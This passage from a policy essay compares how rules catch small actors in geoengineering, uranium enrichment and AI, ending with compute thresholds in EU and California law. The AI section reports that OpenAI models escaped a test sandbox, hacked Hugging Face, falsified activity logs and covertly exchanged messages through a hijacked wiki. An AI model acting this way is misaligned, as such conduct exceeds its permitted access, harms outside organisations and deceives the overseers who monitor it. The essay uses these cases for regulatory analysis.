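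Investigators searched the company's premises in March 2013 and seized documents. According to *Haida Gwai iron experiment* (2013), the company then dismissed George and asked a court to quash the search warrant. The dispute over the search was still going on more than a year after the release.

### Rules with no minimum size

The Weather Modification Reporting Act of 1971 applies to anyone in the United States who deliberately tries to change the atmosphere. The United States Code's *Weather Modification Activities or Attempts; Reporting Requirement* (2011) defines a person to include individuals, companies and state governments, and it sets no minimum quantity, so the activity triggers the rule regardless of the actor's size. The Act exempts people working solely for the federal government, the largest potential operator. The regulations under the Act specifically list changing the Earth's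 exchange of solar radiation by releasing gases or aerosols.

This broad rule stays manageable because it covers only activities intended to change the atmosphere. Iseman points out that an airliner crossing the United States emits more than 6 kg of sulfur dioxide, about twice the load of the company's largest balloon. The airline files no report because it isn't trying to change the atmosphere. However, the Act only requires reports to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and does not let the agency forbid a launch. The Act also did not apply to the flights in Mexico.

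State bans also apply according to the activity. Tennessee's 2024 law and Florida's 2025 law both cover deliberate attempts to change temperature, weather or sunlight. By July 2025 three states had bans and 29 others had proposed them. The penalties can reach $10,000 a day or $100,000 per violation, far more than the federal maximum. But particles cross state borders, and a company can avoid a ban by launching from a state without one.

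The London Protocol, a 1996 treaty against dumping at sea, also regulates an act, whatever the size of the actor. It binds governments, which must enforce it through their own laws. In 2008 its members agreed, in a non-binding resolution, to allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research. They adopted a binding amendment in 2013, but a decade later too few countries had ratified it for it to take effect. The dispute over Haida Gwaii was therefore about whether the work counted as research, and a smaller release would have raised the same question. The treaty restricts the release of particles into the air even less. Its scientific advisers warned in 2023 of possible "deleterious effects" from reflecting sunlight, but they have no power to prohibit it.

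So the rules covered both actors on paper, except for the Mexican flights, but regulators still had to find them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the 1971 Act works in practice. Its report *Weather Modification* (2026) found that NOAA does not look for unreported activity. NOAA had asked one solar geoengineering operator for overdue reports, but only after hearing about its activities from outside sources. The operator had not known that the Act applied to it. GAO does not name the operator, but it was probably Make Sunsets, the only private company that the EPA knew to have deployed such technology in the United States.

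The reports were hard to use. NOAA's public database held 1,084 files in February 2025, of which four described solar geoengineering, but none carried that label. GAO estimated that 78% of initial reports had at least one error, and found that four of ten states had publicly listed weather modification projects that were missing from the database.

The maximum fine under the Act is $10,000, the same as in 1971, and it applies only to people who break the law knowingly and wilfully. NOAA has never imposed one. Make Sunsets sold the credits for one launch for $2,200, so the maximum fine is less than the income from five such launches.

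### Stardust

Stardust Solutions has far more money. Former Israeli government physicists founded it in 2023 as a Delaware company with headquarters near Tel Aviv. It raised $60 million in October 2025, the largest funding round in the field, which brought its total to $75 million. It hopes to have its technology ready by the end of the decade and to sell it to governments.

Meyer (2025) reports that Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says the company will not deploy until governments authorise it. Yedvab also told DW that Stardust would work only with governments that have "adequate regulatory frameworks". For now these promises barely restrict the company. Its $75 million is about 2% of what Smith and Wagner thought necessary just to prepare an aircraft programme, so it could not deploy on a large scale without government money anyway. The promises would matter more if a government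 with weak rules offered a contract, because Stardust would then decide whether those rules were adequate.

In April 2026 Stardust published its own guidelines for research and development. A month later it revealed, in six studies it planned to submit for peer review, that its particles are made of silica (Hiar, 2026, *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*). Accounts of its outdoor work differ. Hiar and Mathiesen (2025), in *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*, described a test planned for April 2026 that would keep the particles inside an aircraft, but Chalmin expected the company to release them at an altitude of about 18 km. Poulin considers it unclear whether any outdoor test has happened. In September 2026 the company's funding was still $75 million, and it was still looking for government customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m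 to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

A capital threshold of $50 million would cover Stardust but miss Make Sunsets, the only one of the two with a public record of releases. That would suit a rule meant to prevent an unauthorised change to the climate, because Stardust is much closer to a technology that could work at scale. Knowing about every release would require a rule based on the activity.

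### Whether tiny releases matter

Many researchers and environmentalists worry less about the gas than about public reactions to it. They complain that Make Sunsets discredits more responsible research, Poulin reports. Such research is already easy to stop. A Harvard team worked from 2015 on a plan to release chalk-like particles from a balloon, but abandoned it in 2024 after Indigenous and environmental groups opposed a test flight over Sweden. The same year, officials in Alameda, California, shut down a University of Washington experiment that had sprayed salt water from a retired aircraft carrier for 20 minutes. Public pressure works well on universities because they have reputations and funders to protect. It has not stopped Make Sunsets, which answered the EPA and launched five more balloons within weeks, Green Prophet reported.

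Each credit is sold as offsetting a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year, but much of that carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Even if the credit worked as claimed, a customer would have to buy another every year to keep offsetting the same tonne. Buyers who overlook this may feel less need to cut their emissions. No standards exist for checking such credits, and SRM360's *Cooling credits* notes that policymakers have been advised to ban their sale.

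Small releases could also make larger ones easier. Make Sunsets received a patent in 2025 on a system for lifting sulfur dioxide by balloon, and lets other companies use it for free if they release less than a tonne a year. Each time a launch goes unpunished, someone else may conclude that they don't need permission.

David Bookbinder, a lawyer at the Environmental Integrity Project, thinks the EPA chose the wrong target. Bookbinder told Inside Climate News that a hundred years of launches at the company's pace would release less sulfur dioxide than an industrial facility emits in two days. The real danger, in Bookbinder's view, is that nothing would stop someone from releasing large amounts. Bookbinder does support regulation, and in 2024 joined others in petitioning NOAA to widen its reporting rules and plan for regulating such releases.

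Broad bans can also do harm by stopping cloud seeding, which tries to produce more rain or snow. Five of the states that had proposed bans by July 2025 were running cloud-seeding programmes. It is hard to say how much Make Sunsets contributed to these bills, because some of the public concern is about aircraft contrails, which are unrelated to geoengineering.

Little evidence so far supports the fear of imitators. In July 2025, three years after the first balloon, the EPA still knew of no other private company releasing particles to cool the planet in the United States. An operator that avoided publicity might have escaped notice, but it would have had little reason to act, because a few kilograms of gas do nothing except attract attention. Make Sunsets sells credits but is still not financially secure. In December 2026, *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported that the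 company had 13 months of cash left.

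## Uranium enrichment, from vast plants to small centrifuge halls

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with less than 1% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power stations and to about 90% for a typical bomb. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes producing bomb material, whether enriched uranium or plutonium, as the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon. In the early nuclear age, it also required some of the largest industrial plants in the world, which is why enrichment became the standard example of controlling a technology by watching large facilities. Enrichment plants have since become far smaller, and the controls have had to be adapted to them.

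### Why the early plants were hard to hide

Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each pass enriches the gas so slightly that even a modest output requires a very long chain of compressors and barriers, so a diffusion plant cannot be small. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under a single roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit (Kemp 2014, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*).

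A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards. It separates much more at each step than diffusion does, and an operator can start with a small plant and add machines later. Acamedia's *Uranium Enrichment*, which reproduces a text by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts the electricity needed per unit of enrichment at about 2,500 kilowatt-hours for diffusion and 50 for modern centrifuges, a fiftyfold difference. Centrus Energy, an American enrichment company, claims a saving of 95%, or twentyfold. Either reduction removes most of what made the old plants conspicuous. Wood and colleagues calculate that a centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a food-service business, compared with 10,000 for diffusion. From outside, a centrifuge plant can look like any other industrial building. Kemp estimates that a plant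 able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

American officials foresaw this. In 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that it would "not be too difficult" to build a small secret centrifuge plant. In its report, included in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), the company estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce weapons material, and a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, about eight. The less industrial countries would also need foreign help and struggle to keep the plant completely secret. Four years later the company raised its estimate for industrial countries to eight years, or five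 if they knew something of American work. One official thought that 20 to 30 countries already had the necessary skills.

### Four layers of control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, applies safeguards to the nuclear material that countries declare. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find there. Safeguards are supposed to reveal an attempt to make a bomb early enough for other governments to respond, but they cannot physically stop it. Detecting an attempt in time is difficult with centrifuges because a civilian plant can quickly switch to making weapons material.

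Export controls make it harder to buy the equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union began to set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test, and its members restrict sales of enrichment technology. Inspections beyond declared sites came later and require an additional agreement, which each country may refuse. National intelligence agencies look for what inspectors and customs officers miss.

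Nuclear safeguards also once had a size threshold. Countries could sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspended most of the usual checks, if by their own account they had very little nuclear material. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a stricter version. The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about countries that keep the original, and 15 countries still had it in 2024.

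### Iraq before 1991

For years inspectors visited the facilities Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre: two reactors, a small store and a small laboratory. After the Gulf War the head of the inspection team, Dimitri Perricos, discovered that the site was much larger. According to the Washington Institute, most of Iraq's secret development work had taken place in an area of the site that safeguards inspectors had never visited. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) credits the nuclear specialist Mark Hibbs with helping to show that Iraq was perhaps only three years from a weapon.

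Export controls slowed Iraq down. Its centrifuge project began in 1987 and floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped, and Iraq tested a machine only days before the war reached the country in January 1991. Iraq also tried an electromagnetic method that the United States had abandoned because it used so much electricity. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production*, Iraq liked the method because it was relatively simple and Iraq could buy the magnet material without running into trade restrictions. The controls seem to have pushed Iraq towards a technology that should have been easier to spot, but inspectors missed it because they looked only at declared buildings.

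Foreign intelligence agencies did little better. According to the IAEA, the press had speculated for years about secret activities, but nobody had given the agency hard information, and national governments held what little more existed. After the war, a Security Council resolution gave inspectors such broad powers that one of them, interviewed by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), recalled "dream conditions for verification". Iraq still concealed much of its centrifuge work until August 1995, when it released a large amount of information after a senior general, Hussein Kamel, left the country.

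The IAEA responded with the voluntary Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In 2024, 182 countries had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and 137 of those had also brought the protocol into force. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 countries. For most of the others, it could confirm that the declared material was in peaceful use but could not rule out a hidden plant.

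### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. He copied its centrifuge blueprints and took them to Pakistan. A 1960 agreement between governments to keep the technology secret did not prevent the theft, the National Security Archive notes. Khan then used contacts in Europe to equip a secret plant at Kahuta. Many of the parts also had ordinary industrial uses, which made them harder to control. The US government made only half-hearted attempts to stop the programme because Pakistan was useful in the Cold War.

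Khan later sold old centrifuge parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. Iraq refused an offer because it feared a sting operation. According to Heinonen (2020), in *Annex*, North Korea also received help, some of it probably under a missile deal between governments. Libya eventually gave up its programme under British and American pressure, and most of its equipment went to the United States.

Khan's network shows two weaknesses in export controls. Once Khan had the drawings, anyone could copy them, and no later rule could recall them. Parts suppliers were also willing to sell, and some of their governments were slow to stop them. But Khan's customers were all states. In 2004 the Security Council required every country to outlaw private trade in nuclear weapons technology, though Wood and colleagues point out that poorer governments find this hard to enforce.

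### Natanz and Fordow

Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and components from Khan's network in 1987. Safeguards and export controls failed to expose the programme for more than 15 years. Sources outside government revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, and Iran confirmed the following February that it was building two plants. Once inspectors knew where to go, they found undeclared enrichment experiments, documents about weapons, and traces of highly enriched uranium that suggested some of the equipment had come from abroad. Iran has always said its programme is peaceful.

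Intelligence agencies did better with Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, a few days after Iran told the IAEA that it was building another plant. Governments still had to decide what to do about the plants they found. Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council repeatedly ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, but Iran mostly ignored the demands, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). A 2015 deal limited enrichment and widened inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

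On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a further enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined the campaign. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

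Iran has also not said what happened to its stock of highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. A second war began in February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. Bombing can wreck a plant whose location is known, but here it also left outsiders knowing less about the remaining material than before.

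### Kemp's argument

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a former State Department adviser, concludes that export controls can no longer be the main means of preventing proliferation. In his view, nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold. The machine has changed little, while ordinary engineering and manufacturing have improved. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

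The history offers some support. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts 13 of the 20 states in Kemp's study as having built enrichment facilities without outside help. Most states that could have gone on to build a weapon, including Italy and Sweden, did not. Kemp thinks they valued their economic and security ties more, and that a general aversion to nuclear weapons also played a part. He would therefore put more effort into addressing why governments want a bomb.

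Kemp would keep the controls because they force a country to develop its own machines, which takes time, and limit the spread of more powerful designs. They can also be decisive against a badly organised government. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions held them back.

### The replies

Several specialists doubt that home-made programmes are as common as Kemp suggests. Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who spoke at the event described in the Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing Hype* (2010), have studied how states, companies and smuggling networks supply countries seeking nuclear weapons, which rarely succeed without outside help. ExportControls.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports* adds that enrichment has generally required more foreign help than the plutonium route.

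North Korea became the test case. The American scientist Siegfried Hecker visited a new hall of 2,000 centrifuges there in November 2010 and was "stunned" by its size and sophistication (Hecker 2010). In 2013 Kemp and Joshua Pollack argued that the country was learning, or had already learned, to make the crucial components itself. Albright and Olli Heinonen replied that some of the machine tools Kemp and Pollack thought were North Korean had come from Europe, and that nobody knew how much the country had stockpiled before sanctions tightened. The Diplomat's *Experts Disagree on Recent North Korean Nuke Advances* (2013) describes the exchange. Neither side could inspect the factories, so the evidence does not settle how self-sufficient North Korea was.

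The case also suggests that export controls help with detection, because a country that has to buy parts abroad leaves evidence of its purchases. According to Quartz, the North Korean plant surprised the United States partly because North Korea had abruptly stopped importing centrifuge parts after 2003. If more countries learn to make all the parts themselves, intelligence agencies will lose one of their best clues.

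The most systematic reply is Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). Ten states have acquired nuclear weapons. Seven did so between 1945 and 1974, about one every four years, when suppliers competed freely. After the superpowers organised the suppliers into a cartel, only two more states acquired them by 1990 and one between 1991 and 2014, while South Africa gave its weapons up. Proliferation thus slowed after the 1970s, when it should have sped up if cheap centrifuges had determined its pace.

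Gheorghe's count does not show that the cartel was responsible, because other changes in the same decade could also have contributed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced the bomb, came into force in 1970, and relations between the superpowers improved. Gheorghe also counts nuclear powers, which leaves out a country that builds centrifuges without building a bomb, while Kemp treats such a country as one that export controls failed to stop and politics restrained.

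The two accounts may be more compatible than they seem. Italy and Sweden had strong industries and little need for a bomb. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya wanted enrichment badly enough to hide it, and all four relied on foreign designs or expertise. Export controls could therefore matter a great deal for the governments most likely to build weapons, even if dozens of others could manage without imports. Gheorghe expects the cartel to weaken as more great powers compete, which would make the restraint of capable countries more important.

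### States gained access, small groups did not

The fiftyfold gain in efficiency turned enrichment from a project for superpowers into one that a middling country could attempt in secret. The argument about cheap technology predicts this shift, and also a further one from states to private groups. However, there is no public evidence that any group without a state behind it has ever enriched uranium for a weapon.

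Lack of money does not explain this, because many companies and some criminal organisations could find $20 million. Kemp's figure covers the plant, but the operator also needs uranium, a team of engineers and technicians, a design for the bomb itself and several undisturbed years. Union Carbide's own project, with no more than 15 people, had a set of linked centrifuges running within 15 months, but the team worked for a large company with government funding and started from a design that an Austrian engineer had brought from the Soviet Union. Libya had a government's resources and bought from Khan's catalogue, yet it never succeeded. A private group would have fewer resources than Libya and more to fear from the police.

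Even a successful group would be far from able to affect the whole planet. One bomb can destroy a city centre, and a cafeteria-sized plant would take another year to produce material for the next. This is close to Bostrom's milder case, in which a small team needs a year to make each device.

Laser enrichment could be more efficient than centrifuges and might be even harder to detect. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* criticises the US government for never properly weighing the benefits of one laser method against the risk that it would spread. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, argued that its duty to prevent proliferation extended only to overseeing the company involved. A regulator that considers one facility at a time can easily miss a technology's effects beyond that facility.

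### Where the comparison with AI breaks

Enrichment and AI training both began in a few very large facilities, and better methods have since reduced the size of facility needed for a given result. Both also have valuable civilian uses that a ban would block. A centrifuge plant that fuels a single commercial reactor could make enough material for dozens of bombs a year, and inspectors cannot tell from the equipment alone what its owner intends.

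The main difference is that nobody can copy fissile material. Every bomb needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium, and if someone steals some, the owner's accounts should reveal the loss. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who found the model still on its developer's computers would learn nothing about who else had it. Once the weights are public, later users can skip training, whereas each new nuclear power has to produce bomb material or obtain it from someone else.

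Khan's blueprints are a closer match for model weights, since he could copy them and sell them repeatedly. But his buyers still had to acquire thousands of precise machines and make them work together, which Libya failed to do. Model weights run on computers already on general sale, although running many copies takes a lot of computers. The closest counterpart to uranium in AI is the advanced chip, a physical product made in a small number of factories. Proposals for a treaty to monitor chips rely on these features, but chips have far more legitimate users than centrifuges do.

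AI also changes faster. Diffusion plants were running by 1945, but centrifuges reached industrial scale only in the 1960s and 1970s. Governments had decades to adapt but still introduced the Additional Protocol only after Iraq had exposed the gap. At the rates Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall fiftyfold in about three and a half years at most, and possibly in less than one.

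## Training-compute lines in law and the 2026 Hugging Face incident

Nuclear safeguards had to change because centrifuges shrank the plants inspectors were watching for. AI laws may face a similar problem sooner, because several use training compute to decide which models to regulate. Two disclosures in 2026 bear on whether compute is a good criterion. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. In December, a co-founder of Anthropic said that most of the models the company had released that year fell below California's compute threshold.

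### What each threshold triggers

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if other evidence shows similar capabilities. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since August 2026.

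The Commission can also change the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Article 51(3) of the Act allows updates but gives no formula for them. The paper also cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The largest training runs have doubled in size about every six months, or grown tenfold in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer near the frontier.

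California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A developer above the threshold must publish basic information about each new frontier model it releases and report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days.

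Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must assess the risks of using their models internally and send the state a summary, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers that break the law.

Only the legislature can change California's training-compute threshold. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a frontier model, but lawmakers removed this power to address opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definition every year but can only recommend changes.

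New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ figure and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires developers to get permission before training a model. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, so California's law lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives officials ways to check it. If a threshold misses an important model, the government therefore loses information it was relying on to write better rules.

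### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter, but argue that it should not by itself determine which precautions a developer takes, because a model's risks also depend on many other factors. In their proposal, a regulator would use a compute threshold to decide which developers to question, and then rely on tests and risk assessments.

To estimate the compute for the main stage of training a language model, engineers use a simple approximation:

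training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta could have estimated this before training began. The total is nearly four times the EU threshold but less than half of California's.

A compute threshold can alert the regulator months before a model's capabilities can be tested. By the time there is a model to test, its developer may already be using it internally, and the Hugging Face hack showed that a model can harm outsiders before its release. A threshold also spares small developers the cost of compliance, because a university laboratory, for example, can calculate its training compute and see that it is far below the threshold.

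Outsiders can check a model's training compute more easily than most of its other properties. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters with fast internal networks capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would take just under 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A government that knew where such clusters were would therefore know who could cross the threshold quickly. So far, though, governments have relied on figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical system for verifying those figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom.

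### Hooker's objection

In July 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker published an influential criticism, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that thresholds as governments then used them were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Newer small models were already outperforming much larger old ones. Hooker gave the example of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which did better than the previous year's Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters.

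Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, for example by giving it tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers, and some of these improvements add little or nothing to training compute. Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. Without such predictions, a threshold like 10²⁵ is partly a guess. Hooker recommended, among other things, updating thresholds as the field changes, combining several risk measures, and setting clearer rules for counting compute.

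California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related argument two months later when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. He warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models.

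Defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler, writing shortly after Hooker, agreed that regulators would have to update thresholds and add other measures. In 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* preferred compute to other measures of a model's cost but recommended that lawmakers combine it with other criteria. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* favors the clear and limited scope that the thresholds give SB 53, but it also says the definition of a frontier model could be better.

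The reply works best when a law imposes light duties, so that a wrongly included developer loses little, and when the regulator can update an outdated threshold. SB 53's duties are fairly light, but the legislature removed the quickest way to update its threshold. The reply is also weaker if dangerous models fall *below* the threshold, because the first filter will miss them.

### Why California did not require a report

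Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later and called the hack an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ABC7's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). SB 53 is a law about serious incidents at AI companies, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under it, Mission Local reported.

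Snow's phrase could refer to either of two thresholds. SB 53 requires a report only if both the model's training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the event fits the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

The public evidence points to the definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The hack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss, so none of those three applies.

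The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. To count, the deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring it about, and it must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading seems closer to the text they quote. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

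Arnold and Llerena were less sure about deception, because in July OpenAI had not said whether the models tried to hide their actions. According to Mission Local, a later investigation by the research group METR found that the models had falsified some of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that they were deceptive. Arnold and Llerena considered the remaining condition, catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy, and they concluded only that the law arguably did not apply.

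A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all security breaches at AI companies. This also fits the explanation, because it concerns the type of event rather than the size of the model. The narrow definition was partly a result of negotiation. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, and limited the reporting of some hacking incidents to cases with physical harm.

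Nobody has shown or ruled out that the compute threshold played a part in the incident. OpenAI identified one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and described another as more capable and unreleased. The public does not know how much compute either took to train. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met its thresholds when the law passed. Even if she meant the compute threshold, we can't tell from her remark whether OpenAI's newer models had exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP by the summer of 2026.

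Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the threshold as several orders of magnitude above the current generation of models. That cannot be right, because Llama 3.1 had already come within a factor of three of it in 2024. The public has no way to settle such disagreements when only the developer can check whether a model crosses the threshold.

### The same incident in Europe

The European rules appear to have led to a report where California's did not. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the hack reportable under the AI Act and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's AI Office. The difference in what counts as an incident explains this more simply than the EU's lower compute threshold does. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, companies have five days to report a cybersecurity breach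 and, separately, 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A breach can therefore be reportable in Europe even if nobody is hurt.

European law also has a gap. The Next Web points out that the duty to report begins when a company places a model on the market, whereas OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the hack was an internal research model it had never released. This is hard to reconcile with Herbosch's view that the incident was reportable, though Herbosch also warns that future incidents might not be.

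OpenAI filed a European report on another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and The Next Web notes that no existing monitoring had caught it. A developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed, whatever threshold the law sets.

### What OpenAI and California want to change

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), it was the first major AI company to request changes. OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, which it would define as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger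 cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

These amendments would cover an event like the Hugging Face hack only if the model involved counts as a frontier model. If its training used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a wider definition of an incident would make no difference. Arnold and Llerena propose a broader rule that would have developers report events that reveal unexpected capabilities or security failures, even without harm, and would let regulators refine the list of reportable events as they learn more. To limit the reporting burden, they suggest periodic reports for most incidents and urgent reports only for the most severe.

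California published its own review on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the main recommendations. The state would set minimum safety standards, instead of leaving them to companies, and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and prepare ways to shut down their models, which the state could order in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The Government Operations Agency prepared the review with Cal OES and four outside experts.

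The recommendations would impose much heavier duties than SB 53 does, so the choice of threshold matters more. A developer wrongly covered by a disclosure law has to write some reports. Under the proposed rules, it would also have to pay for outside testing, and a powerful model that the threshold missed could be exempt from that testing.

Besides relying on SB 53, California has sued OpenAI over the hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit two days before the review appeared, alleging that the company lacked adequate safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can punish carelessness after the event and may uncover documents, but it gives officials no warning about the next model.

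### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

The clearest evidence about the compute threshold is a December 2026 post in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Claude models are among the most capable in the world, but if McCandlish counted compute as SB 53 requires, most of those released in 2026 were not frontier models under that law.

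The statement covers only "most" of the models and doesn't identify them, so the largest and most capable ones could still be above the threshold. The total may include small, cheap models that nobody would expect to reach it. The statement also gives no figure for each model. A model at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross the threshold with slightly more training, while one at 10²⁵ would suggest that California's number was too high by a factor of ten.

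Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on how compute is counted. SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run, but counts each model separately. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a base model and then makes three versions of it, each with a further 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Each version counts as 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and falls below the threshold, although the company has used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Developers might also disagree about whether to count the compute that another model used to generate training data.

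Even so, the statement is a serious problem for a threshold of 10²⁶. Hooker's 2024 criticism was about what might happen as methods improved. McCandlish's figure suggests that it has happened at a leading developer within a year of SB 53 taking effect. The company itself disclosed the figure, and SB 53 gave the public no other way to learn it.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

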